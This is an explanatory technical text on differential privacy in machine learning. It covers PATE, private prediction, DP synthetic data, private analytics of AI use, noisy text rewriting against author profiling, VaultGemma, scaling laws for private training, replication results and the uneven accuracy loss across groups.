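DP-SGD adds noise during training. A developer can instead train normally and add noise later to a model's answers, published statistics or a synthetic dataset. People can also add noise to their own writing before sharing it. These methods protect different people, so the choice depends on whose data is at risk as well as on accuracy.

### Teachers that vote

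PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, trains many ordinary models and adds noise only when combining their votes. It builds on sample and aggregate, a 2007 method that splits a dataset into separate parts, runs any algorithm on each part and combines the results privately. One person's record can affect only the part that contains it. Papernot and Thakurta explain that the method does not depend on the internal workings of the models.

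Suppose a group of hospitals wants a model that detects pneumonia. The hospitals have 50,000 private X-rays with diagnoses and a public collection of X-rays without diagnoses.

1. Split the private X-rays into 250 sets of 200, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each set.
3. Show a public X-ray to every teacher and count the votes. Suppose 190 say "pneumonia" and 60 say "healthy".
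4. Add Laplace noise with scale 20 to each count. If the draws are −14 and 25, the counts become 176 and 85.
5. Record only the winning label, "pneumonia".
6. Label more public X-rays in the same way, train a new model (the student) on them, and release the student. The teachers stay secret.

One patient's data can change one teacher, which may switch its vote. One count then falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, a total change of 2, so each label has an ε of 2/20, or 0.1. All of a patient's images are in one set, so the guarantee covers the patient rather than a single image, without extra noise.

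The noise reverses a vote of 190 to 60 about 0.3% of the time and a vote of 130 to 120 about 38% of the time. Clear votes also use less of the privacy budget, because when the teachers largely agree, one patient barely changes the probability of either label, and the true privacy loss is far below 0.1. For 1,000 labels, simple addition gives a total ε of 100. At δ = 0.00001, zCDP accounting gives about 20, and PATE's original analysis, which accounts for the margin, gives about 1.8 if every vote is as clear as 190 to 60. The margins are private data too, so an ε calculated from them needs its own noise before it is published.

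PATE is a good choice for classification when there is plenty of private data, as well as similar public data to label. It also works with models that don't learn from gradients, such as decision trees. It is a poor choice for a hospital with 2,000 patients, because each of 250 teachers would learn from the data of only eight patients.

### Private prediction and its budget

Private prediction answers users' questions directly with the noisy votes, without training a student model. Each answer draws on the private data again, so it uses up more of the privacy budget.

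Suppose the hospitals set a total budget of ε = 2 at δ = 0.00001 and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each count. A switched vote moves the two counts by a Euclidean distance of √2, so each answer costs ρ = (√2)²/(2σ²) = 1/σ² in zCDP terms. A total ε of 2 corresponds to a total ρ of about 0.08, which gives

number of questions ≈ 0.08 × σ²

| Noise on each count (σ) | Questions before the budget runs out | Chance that noise reverses a 190–60 vote |
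|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | below 0.001% |
| 40 | 128 | 1% |
| 80 | 512 | 13% |

At σ = 40, a service with 1,000 new questions a day would use up its privacy budget in about three hours. If there were 1,000 teachers and they agreed to the same extent, σcould rise to 160 with the same 1% error, and the budget would last about 2,050 questions. But the hospitals would need four times as much data in total to train each teacher equally well.

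The service can store its answers and repeat them without using more of the privacy budget. Once the budget runs out, the service has to refuse new questions or train new teachers on other patients' data. Anyone with access could also exhaust the budget by sending junk questions. Private prediction therefore suits a small number of valuable questions, such as a research team's request to classify 100 difficult cases. For a busy service, a PATE student or a model trained with DP-SGD is better because its answers use no further budget.

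### Protecting the person a prediction is about

The noisy votes protect the patients whose X-rays trained the teachers, but not the new patient whose X-ray the teachers classify, because a prediction can reveal something about its input. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health app that recommends insulin. Someone who sees the recommendation and already knows the user's age, sex and height may be able to narrow down the user's body mass index.

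Their remedy comes from certified robustness, a set of methods for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The service makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each copy and releases the most common answer. If that answer is provably the same, with confidence of at least 1 − α, for every input within distance R of the original, the input has "(R, α)-Robust Privacy". An attacker who sees the answer then has an advantage of at most α/2 in distinguishing the original from any other input within that distance.

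In one test, the median range of possible values for a sensitive attribute, given the answer, grew from 23.50 to 29.96. This gain is modest, and an answer can still reveal that someone's value is high. The effect was much larger in a second test, where an attacker repeatedly queried a face classifier to reconstruct a typical image of a chosen class. The attacker's success rate fell from 73% to 4%. At a setting that allowed 21% success, the classifier was still 98.4% accurate, whereas DP-SGD reduced accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection.

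DP-SGD's weak result is unsurprising because the typical appearance of a class is a general pattern, which differential privacy allows a model to learn. The noise therefore stops this attack mainly by making the model worse. Jin and colleagues present their method as an addition to differential privacy. The method does not prevent an attacker from copying the model's overall behaviour through many queries. It also does not prevent profiling by the company that runs the model, because the company has the exact input.

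### Synthetic data

Differentially private synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates from a noisy summary of real ones. All the privacy loss occurs when the program makes the summary. Post-processing uses no more of the privacy budget, so an organisation can give the same file to many analysts, who can train any number of models on it. This makes synthetic data more convenient than private prediction when nobody knows in advance what questions analysts will ask.

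If a survey asks a million people 30 yes/no questions, there are about a billion possible sets of answers, so a noisy count for every set would be almost entirely noise. Programs therefore usually measure smaller tables, such as one for each of the 435 pairs of questions. Each person adds 1 to one cell in every table, so the sensitivity is √435, or about 21. At ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each cell has a standard deviation of about 52. The program then generates artificial people whose answers match the noisy tables as closely as possible.

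An error of 52 hardly matters among a million people, but in a survey of 2,000 it is about 10% of a typical cell of 500 people. The artificial records can also lose patterns that involve three or more questions, because the program never measured them. An organisation that knows which few statistics it needs will usually get better accuracy by publishing those directly.

A developer can fine-tune a language model on private documents with DP-SGD and publish the text it generates. This synthetic text has the same privacy guarantee as the training, provided that generating it involves no further access to the private documents. Under the same condition, text generated by Google's VaultGemma has a guarantee of ε = 2 per training sequence.

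Private prediction can generate text without private training. Suppose a company has a million customer reviews, each from a different person. It gives each of 250 copies of a language model a different review in its prompt, and the copies vote on each next token. The vote covers only a short list of tokens that the model proposes without a review in its prompt, because adding noise to tens of thousands of candidates would often make an absurd word win. With noise of σ = 40, the privacy budget lasts for 128 tokens, or about 95 words. The next text uses 250 other reviews, so each customer's review is used for only one text, and the company can produce 4,000 texts with a guarantee of ε = 2 for every customer.

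A generator trained without differential privacy can copy real records into its output, so synthetic data are not necessarily private. Even when the generator is differentially private, good synthetic data preserve the general patterns that most profiling relies on.

### Summaries of how people use AI

Companies want to know what people use their AI tools for, but recordings and chats are often sensitive. Google has built a system that counts the topics in transcripts without letting its staff read them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app on Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises audio. The system analyses a subset of transcripts from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

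1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it.
2. A key service gives the decryption key only to those programs. The service and the programs run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas that hide their data from Google.
3. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, assigns the transcript to a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting".
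4. Another program limits each contribution, adds up the categories, adds noise and releases only the resulting histogram.

Lagzdin and Ramage state a user-level ε of 1 for the published example, without giving δ. Analysts can change the language model's instructions freely because the noise protects the final count. If an analyst asked whether each transcript mentions a certain insurance policy number, and only one did, the published count at ε = 1 would reveal little about whether the true count was 0 or 1. The system also withholds very rare categories. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the example of "alien encounter", a category whose appearance alone could expose the one person who recorded such a story.

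The noise reduces accuracy only slightly at this scale. According to Tandon, one batch can contain on the order of 100,000 inputs, so a topic that makes up 1% of them has a count of about 1,000.

The technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), describes a weaker privacy unit than the announcement does. The system treats each upload as a separate unit, so someone with ten uploads in the same histogram could have an ε of 10. Cheu and colleagues advise analysts who want a weekly guarantee per user to control when phones upload data. They also planned to let the system regroup uploads by user.

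The limit on contributions must also be set with differential privacy. The system can automatically set a limit, such as the maximum number of categories per upload, at about the 83rd percentile. Suppose an attacker mixes Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that have one category each and 17 that have two. The exact 83rd percentile would then be Alice's own number, revealing whether she had a second, embarrassing category. The system therefore adds noise when it estimates the percentile, and uses a separate random sample of uploads for the estimate.

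The language model infers something about each recording, but the inference stays inside the TEE and Google receives only noisy totals. This protection depends on the hardware as well as the noise. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of encrypted data, program timing or patterns of memory use.

### Rewriting text with noise

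Noisy rewriting is the use of differential privacy that most directly targets profiling from writing. Software on the writer's device changes a message before a website or an AI model receives it. This is the local model of differential privacy, which requires any two original texts to have similar probabilities of producing any given output.

Many tools use the randomness that language models already have. A model gives each possible next token a score and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T). The temperature T controls how random the choice is. If the software limits the scores to a range of width Δ, each token has

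ε = 2Δ / T

With Δ = 1 and T = 1, ε is 2 per token, so a 200-token text has a total ε of 400. Other tools replace words one at a time with similar words, or turn the whole text into a list of numbers, add noise to the list and generate new text from it.

Such large totals are hard to avoid. If a billion messages are equally likely, a reader who sees the rewritten text at ε = 10 can identify the original with a probability of at most 0.002%, so ε must be much larger for the text to convey its message. An ε that large gives no useful guarantee for a trait with few possible values, such as the writer's gender. Any protection these tools give in practice comes from how they change the text, and only experiments can measure it.

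Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, show that the stated ε is a poor guide to a tool's output. They ran six tools on a short product review that ended with a plea not to share the writer's name. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt, which asks a language model for a paraphrase, returned the review almost word for word. DP-BART, which adds noise to a numerical version of the text, produced an unrelated invitation to click on a link. At ε = 10, DP-Prompt returned a string of unconnected words and DP-BART returned nothing. One reason the tools differ is that DP-Prompt's ε applies to each token, while DP-BART's applies to the whole text.

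### Trait inference before and after rewriting

The most informative experiment, in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025), compares rewriting with and without noise. PrivFill, the version without noise, removes one sentence at a time and has a language model fill the gap from the surrounding text. PrivFillDP does the same but chooses each token with the noisy method described above.

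They then used text that had gone through the same tool to train attackers to guess a Trustpilot reviewer's gender, which of ten people wrote a Yelp review, and which of 28 people wrote an Enron email. The last two columns show how often a classifier trained on rewritten news articles found the right topic, and how close in meaning those articles were to the originals, where 1 is identical.

| Rewriting method | Gender guessed | Yelp author guessed | Enron author guessed | News topic found | Similarity of meaning |
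|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 96% | 46% | 99% | 1 |
| PrivFill, no guarantee | 63% | 67% | 18% | 98% | 0.80 |
| PrivFillDP, ε = 2 per token | 59% | 61% | 12% | 97% | 0.65 |
| PrivFillDP, ε = 1.33 per token | 58% | 36% | 8% | 90% | 0.35 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 2 per token | 60% | 19% | 15% | 88% | 0.59 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 1.33 per token | 58% | 19% | 8% | 29% | 0.20 |
| DP-BART, ε = 500 per text | 58% | 42% | 11% | 47% | 0.17 |

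Men wrote 58% of the Trustpilot test reviews, so an attacker who identifies the writer's gender 58% of the time does no better than one who always guesses "male". Several of the noisy methods reduced the attacker to this level and ordinary rewriting did not, but those noisy methods left little of the original meaning. A classifier can still identify a news article's topic from a few surviving words, such as "striker" or "shares", so a reader would lose far more than the classifier did.

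Some published measures of usefulness are even easier to satisfy. In Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025), *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, a classifier trained on Yelp reviews rewritten by DP-BART at ε = 500 told positive from negative reviews with 93.5% accuracy. A program that always answered "positive" would have done just as well, because 93.5% of the test reviews were positive.

The choice of attacker matters as much. The same study tested 1-Diffractor, a tool that replaces single words, at ε = 0.1 per word, or about 18 per review. On the original Yelp reviews, an attacker named the right author 96% of the time. On the rewritten reviews, an attacker trained on ordinary reviews was right 42% of the time, but one trained on rewritten reviews was right 81%. The tool left common words such as "the" unchanged, and habits in using such words help to identify authors. Anyone with a copy of the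 tool can train the stronger attacker, so 81% is the better measure of how well the tool protects authors.

Replacing words one at a time also leaves clues in the context. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) gave language models three pairs of original and noisy texts, then asked them to restore other noisy texts. They tested this on Yelp reviews rewritten with a tool called SanText, at its strictest setting with a fixed privacy budget per review. GPT-4o mini raised the similarity to the original meaning from 0.42 to 0.62. It also replaced the author's style with its own, and the success rate of an attacker trained on rewritten text fell from 83% to 69%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the success rate of an attacker trained on ordinary reviews rose from 43% to 58%. The researchers recommend that writers consider running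 such a repair themselves before publishing. This uses no extra privacy budget, but writers should check how it affects an attacker's success.

Noise also changes the tone of a text. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (Arnold, 2026) compares 9,691 web documents with versions from two rewriting tools. The new versions had fewer personal pronouns, direct questions and references to time and place, and read less like personal or persuasive writing and more like neutral reports. This may help to hide the writer, but it is a serious loss in a letter of complaint or a post asking for advice.

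Adding noise to individual characters works better for the narrower purpose of hiding names and other identifiers. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) tests this on emails and clinical notes that users send to a language model. The model could recover ordinary words from the garbled text much more often than identifying details, which it recovered about as rarely as random words. The method therefore suits prompts in which only the identifiers are sensitive. It is unlikely to prevent inference from ordinary words, since a model that can restore "hook turn" can still guess that the writer lives in Melbourne.

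### Rewriting without a formal guarantee

A language model can also find and remove clues to a writer's traits without adding calibrated noise. *GRASP* (2026) describes adversarial anonymisation, in which one model predicts the traits from the text, another edits the text to remove the clues, and the process repeats for several rounds. The edits concentrate on those clues, whereas a tool that adds noise usually spreads its changes over the whole text.

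Studies differ on which approach protects people better, partly because they measure different things. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) measures whether a model can still infer facts about the people in a text. Adversarial anonymisation scored 0.87 for protection and DP-Prompt scored 0.30. *I Am No One* (2026) measures whether an attacker can recognise the author among ten. The attacker's score, out of 100, was 66 on the original texts, 53 after ordinary paraphrasing, 26 after rewriting that deliberately changed the author's style, and 7 after differentially private rewriting at ε = 25.

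The most private of these texts were unusable. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model, was 41 for the originals, 42 after the style-changing rewrite and about 8,770 after the private rewrite. Paraphrasing with little noise can change the style but keep the facts, while heavy noise destroys both. This would explain how the same family of methods can come last in one study and first in another.

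Rewriting without noise has limits too. In *Beyond PII* (2025), ChatGPT's rewrites prevented the inference in only half of the texts. One participant shortened a comment but kept the word "MBA", which still revealed the writer's education. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that a detailed rewriting prompt preserved more useful content than a minimal one but made people easier to re-identify.

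Sending a private message to an online service for anonymisation reveals it to that service. Running the rewriting model locally avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that adversarial methods can ruin the text when they run on smaller local models. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), however, medium-sized models with automatically tuned instructions performed about as well as commercial online ones.

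*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that edits the revealing words in a post, then appends a short string of tokens that makes a language model refuse to guess the writer's traits. On open models, the two steps together cut the share of correct guesses from around 50% to below 5%. The string doesn't hide any information, so if an attacker deletes it or reads the post themselves, only the edits protect the writer.

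For posting a readable comment, targeted rewriting on the user's own device is currently the better choice, followed by a check of what a different model can still infer. Noisy rewriting is better when the recipient needs only a rough topic and can tolerate damaged text. If the recipient needs only totals, a noisy histogram gives a much stronger privacy guarantee and leaves the original text intact.

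## Measuring and reducing the loss of accuracy

A model trained with differential privacy is usually less accurate than the same model trained without it. Clipping and noise each cause part of this drop. Clipping shortens the longest gradients, so the average step no longer points in the direction given by the full gradients. This biases training because the distortion is similar from step to step. Noise adds variance by pushing each step in a random direction.

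More data reduces the variance caused by the added noise, but not the bias caused by clipping. The noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C the clipping limit and B the batch size. If a hospital network collects ten times as many records and makes its batches ten times as large, each record's chance of entering a batch stays the same. The same σ therefore gives the same ε, but the standard deviation of the noise falls to a tenth. The clipping bias does not change, because a larger batch with the same mix of gradients has the same clipped average.

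A developer can find out whether clipping or noise reduces accuracy more by training once with clipping alone and once with noise alone. Neither run guarantees differential privacy, so both should use public data similar to the private data.

### VaultGemma against ordinary models

Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, shows the combined loss of accuracy at a large scale. The paper *VaultGemma* compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers and the score expected from random guessing.

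| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma, ε = 2 | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending to a short scene) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions without answer options) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

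On HellaSwag, VaultGemma scores 14 points above guessing and Gemma 3 scores 36 points above guessing. The gap between the models is even wider on TriviaQA, which fits the privacy guarantee because much trivia is rare. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can learn facts that many sequences repeat.

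Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from "roughly five years ago". This is a fair but loose summary of mixed results. VaultGemma, their privately trained model, trails GPT-2 by nine points on HellaSwag but scores almost twice as high on TriviaQA, and GPT-2 was six years old when VaultGemma came out. Gemma 3 is also an imperfect control for measuring the accuracy lost to privacy, because it differs from VaultGemma in other ways too.

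In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) added a closer control, Gemma 2 2B, which has the same mix of training data as VaultGemma but twice the parameters. They asked each model to write the text of Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model then split the text into single claims and checked each against the real article. The table shows the percentage of claims that the article supported.

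| Subject of the articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and related topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

The science result is the most worrying. Wikipedia's editors created all of those articles after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have, yet the two did equally well. Where VaultGemma lacked the facts, it wrote fluent false claims.

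VaultGemma still seems to be the largest open language model with fully private pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example of such a model in September 2026, a year after its release.

### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted such laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained versions of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and with 18 levels of noise.

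Their central quantity is the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which is the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient when C is 1. They predict a model's error from this ratio, the number of parameters M and the number of steps T. Accounting software supplies the ratio for any ε, number of people and batch size, without any training. The computing cost in arithmetic operations is roughly

compute ≈ 6 · M · B · S · T

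where S is the length of a sequence in tokens. For a fixed cost, a developer who halves the model can therefore double the batch. Private training gains twice from this exchange. The larger batch lowers the noise on each coordinate, and the smaller model has fewer coordinates to receive noise.

In one configuration from the paper, 10 million people each contribute one sequence of 512 tokens, with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸. The best model has only 49 million parameters and trains for about 11,000 steps with batches of 220,000 sequences. It processes some 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 26,000 for each parameter. Training takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, and more computing power would hardly help. The noise multiplier is about 3.2, so the noise vector is about a tenth as long as the clipping limit.

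The usual rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. With the computing power used for the private model, that rule gives a model trained on 36 billion tokens with about 1.8 billion parameters, 36 times as many as the private model has.

The next table shows how data from more people can make up for a smaller ε, and vice versa. It gives the lowest error (cross-entropy) that McKenna and colleagues predict once extra computing power stops helping.

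| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Ten million people at ε = 4 give almost the same error as one million at ε = 64, and the same exchange works one row up and one row down. A standard approximation for large batches explains why:

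σ/B ≈ √T / (μ · N)

Here N is the number of people, and μ is the most one person can shift the outcome of the whole run, in standard deviations of the noise. At δ = 10⁻⁸, μ is about 0.72 for ε = 4 and 7.1 for ε = 64. Recruiting ten times as many people therefore cuts the noise as much as raising ε from 4 to 64, without weakening anyone's guarantee.

The right-hand side no longer contains the batch size, so beyond some point larger batches stop helping. Each person then takes part so often that σ has to rise almost in proportion to B. With small batches, σ is already close to the minimum that can hide a person in a single step, so a larger ε or more people barely lower it, but a larger batch still helps. Increasing only one of the three budgets soon brings little benefit, so McKenna and colleagues recommend raising them together.

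The laws come from training runs that hardly repeated any text, whereas the configuration above would use each sequence about 240 times. The predictions therefore apply better to a service whose users keep supplying new text than to a fixed collection of 10 million sequences. They also cover only training from scratch. In one check, smaller real batches did better than larger ones at the same noise-batch ratio, which McKenna and colleagues could not fully explain.

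The approach nevertheless worked at a larger scale when Google adapted it to plan VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. The prediction came within 1% of the model's final error. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter during training. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computing power would have trained an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters. Comparing VaultGemma with an ordinary one-billion-parameter model therefore understates the accuracy lost to privacy.

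### Results for images, tables and fine-tuned language models

For images, accuracy depends mostly on whether the model is trained from scratch. In their replication study, Bao and Bindschaedler trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and ran each setting 500 times. The table shows average accuracy, with a different type of network in each row.

| Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
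|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 42.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% | 77.6% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |

Better techniques raise accuracy in the first row to about 61% at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 8. The second figure is higher than the 77.6% without privacy, but only because that baseline lacks the same improvements. Non-private training with well-chosen settings gets well above 90% on CIFAR-10. A private model may therefore appear to match a non-private one only because the developers put too little effort into the non-private model.

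ImageNet itself, with 1,000 categories, is much harder. Among the published results that Bao and Bindschaedler list, the only model trained from scratch reached 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8. A model pretrained on JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset, reached 81.7% at ε = 4.

Results on tabular data vary more. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, private training at ε = 1 hurt the hospital model badly but not the census model. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on four tabular datasets and two image datasets at ε = 5. When they reused the settings that worked best for ordinary training, accuracy fell on all six. Choosing the settings under differential privacy improved accuracy on all six, but the models predicting re-arrest and bar exam results and both image classifiers were still less accurate than the ordinary models.

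Private fine-tuning seems to reduce language models' accuracy only slightly on many benchmarks. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey of the field, reports "only modest drops in utility" for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Learning new facts under differential privacy is harder. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data end in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI products and related topics, and 231 newer articles on science. The table shows what percentage of the model's claims were supported when it then wrote about those subjects.

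| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

At ε = 8, the model learned nothing measurable about the AI products. Yet on many science topics, the model fine-tuned at ε = 16 had better perplexity (the usual measure of how well a model predicts text) than the non-private model, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the loss. Five graduate students also judged a sample of the AI articles. In the better half of these articles, they found support for 54% of the claims from the non-private model and 32% of those from the private one.

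Twenty thousand articles is a small dataset for private training, and the scaling laws suggest that a larger one would help. Repetition also helps, but only to a degree. In a separate test with invented facts, GPT-2 trained at ε = 13 or below did not learn even facts that appeared 900 times during training.

### Which claimed improvements held up

Of the 11 techniques in the replication study, 7 fully replicated, the most useful being self-augmentation. It makes several altered copies of an image, for example by flipping or cropping it, and averages their gradients before clipping. The image still contributes one clipped gradient, so ε doesn't change. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.8%. At ε = 0.1 it rose by only 0.2 points, so a gain at a high ε may disappear at a low one.

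Large batches with a high noise multiplier also improved accuracy consistently, as did changing the order of two kinds of layer in the network. Other techniques were less reliable. An extra normalisation layer raised accuracy by about one point by itself but lowered it when combined with the new layer order. A faster clipping method, which its developers had presented as record-setting, reached 95.1% on one pretrained model, compared with 97.3% for ordinary clipping.

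Random variation between training runs makes methods hard to compare. In the 500 runs from scratch at ε = 1, the best and worst accuracies differed by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 without privacy. Bao and Bindschaedler then simulated a dishonest researcher who trains a model ten times, reports the best three runs as a "new method" and compares them with three random runs of the same method. In fine-tuning at ε = 1, a common rule of thumb (the averages differ by more than the spread of the runs) wrongly indicated an improvement in 397 of 1,000 attempts. A paired t-test, which is stricter, did so in 186. Picking a lucky run also breaks the privacy guarantee, which requires the noise to be truly random.

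Their rule for the number of paired runs needed to detect a real improvement is

runs ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the improvement divided by the standard deviation between runs. An improvement as large as that standard deviation needs about 16 runs, and one twice as large needs about 4.

### Public pretraining and the objection to it

The CIFAR-10 table shows why most practitioners pretrain on public data without noise and then fine-tune on the private data with DP-SGD. Pretraining has already produced general features for edges, faces or sentences, so the model has little left to learn during the noisy steps. But the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

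Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, question whether models pretrained on public web data and then trained with differential privacy should be called private. Text and pictures from the web contain plenty of personal information, which a model can memorise during pretraining. If a model that a company describes as "private" reveals somebody's details, people may stop trusting differential privacy itself. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the benchmarks show how much pretraining helps with sensitive data, since public web data may represent fields such as medicine poorly. Finally, they point out that the models that gain most from pretraining are too large for people's own devices, so users have to send their private data to someone else's server.

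Later evidence supports the privacy objection. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large web-scraped dataset, points out that data a scraper can reach are not necessarily "publicly available" in law. Some of the data came from someone other than the person they describe. Private fine-tuning does not protect the people described, because it doesn't erase what the model has already memorised.

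The benchmark objection is also reasonable. CIFAR-10 contains images of everyday animals and vehicles, and ImageNet has many of both, so 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 is weak evidence of how well a model would do on X-rays. GPT-J's trouble with new AI products also suggests that a model can score well after private fine-tuning mainly because of what it learned in pretraining.

The most direct response to this objection is to apply differential privacy to pretraining as well, as VaultGemma does, but this causes the loss of accuracy described above. Another option is to pretrain on data that involve no people. Bao and Bindschaedler tested a method that begins with computer-generated random patterns, and it reached 72.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. That is far below 97.8% but far above anything they achieved by training from scratch. For tables, *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025)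 uses language models to generate substitute public records. The paper acknowledges that this shifts the problem to the language models, which were also trained on web data.

A more common response is to choose public data more carefully. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps.

1. Train a small model on each public dataset.
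2. Use part of the private data to learn, with DP-SGD, how much weight each dataset should get. There is only one weight per dataset, so the noise does little damage.
3. Pretrain the main model on the public datasets in those proportions.
4. Fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

The two private steps use different people's data, so the total ε is the larger of the two values rather than their sum. Compared with equal weights, the method cut perplexity on Enron employees' emails by up to 16%, with a guarantee covering all of a user's emails. On chest X-rays, it improved the average score for recognising 14 diseases by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. It achieved both gains despite having less data for fine-tuning.

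The text for the email model came from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain sources. This is easier to defend than a general web scrape, although public-domain text can still describe someone's private life. The X-ray experiment is harder to defend, and it clearly illustrates the problem Tramèr and colleagues describe. Its "public" data include MIMIC-CXR, a set of hospital patients' X-rays that the paper cites in its opening lines as an example of sensitive medical records.

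Public pretraining is still a reasonable choice for a hospital that wants to protect its own patients and has no other way to get a usable model. The hospital should say that the privacy guarantee covers its patients but not the people in the pretraining data.

### Who loses the most accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed this with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the training images of the digit 8 to 500, kept about 6,000 of each other digit, and trained at ε = 6.23.

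| Training | Accuracy on "2" | Accuracy on "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Clipping and noise | 98% | 77% |

Accuracy on "8" was 93% with clipping alone or noise alone, but combining them does far more harm. A batch of 256 contains about 28 images of a "2" but only two or three of an "8". The rare digit is difficult for the model to classify, so its gradients are long, and clipping cuts their length from above 100 to 1. The two or three shortened gradients are then added to a sum with noise of 0.8 on every coordinate. They would still move the model slowly in the right direction if there were no noise, and without clipping they would be long enough to stand out from it.

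Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in data about people. A model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training images. A model that classified the mood of tweets lost more accuracy on those in African-American English. Group size was not the only factor, because accuracy on one of the smaller classes in a collection of wildlife photographs was high with and without differential privacy.

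Later work confirms that the effect is common but not universal. Demelius and colleagues found that private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of their six datasets. The gap between men and women widened in predictions of income and re-arrest, but not in predictions of bar exam results. The results also depended on the measure used. When they measured how well the model ranks people instead of how often it is correct, the gap in the income data did not widen, but a gap between people with and without impaired vision appeared in the employment data.

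An earlier study had suggested that the problem goes away if developers choose their settings under differential privacy instead of copying them from ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues also tested this and found that it narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets but brought it back to the ordinary level on only one. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives three theoretical causes for the gap: weaker signals in some groups' data, heavier clipping and smaller numbers. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) likewise treats the outcome as dependent on the data, with the gap able to widen or narrow.

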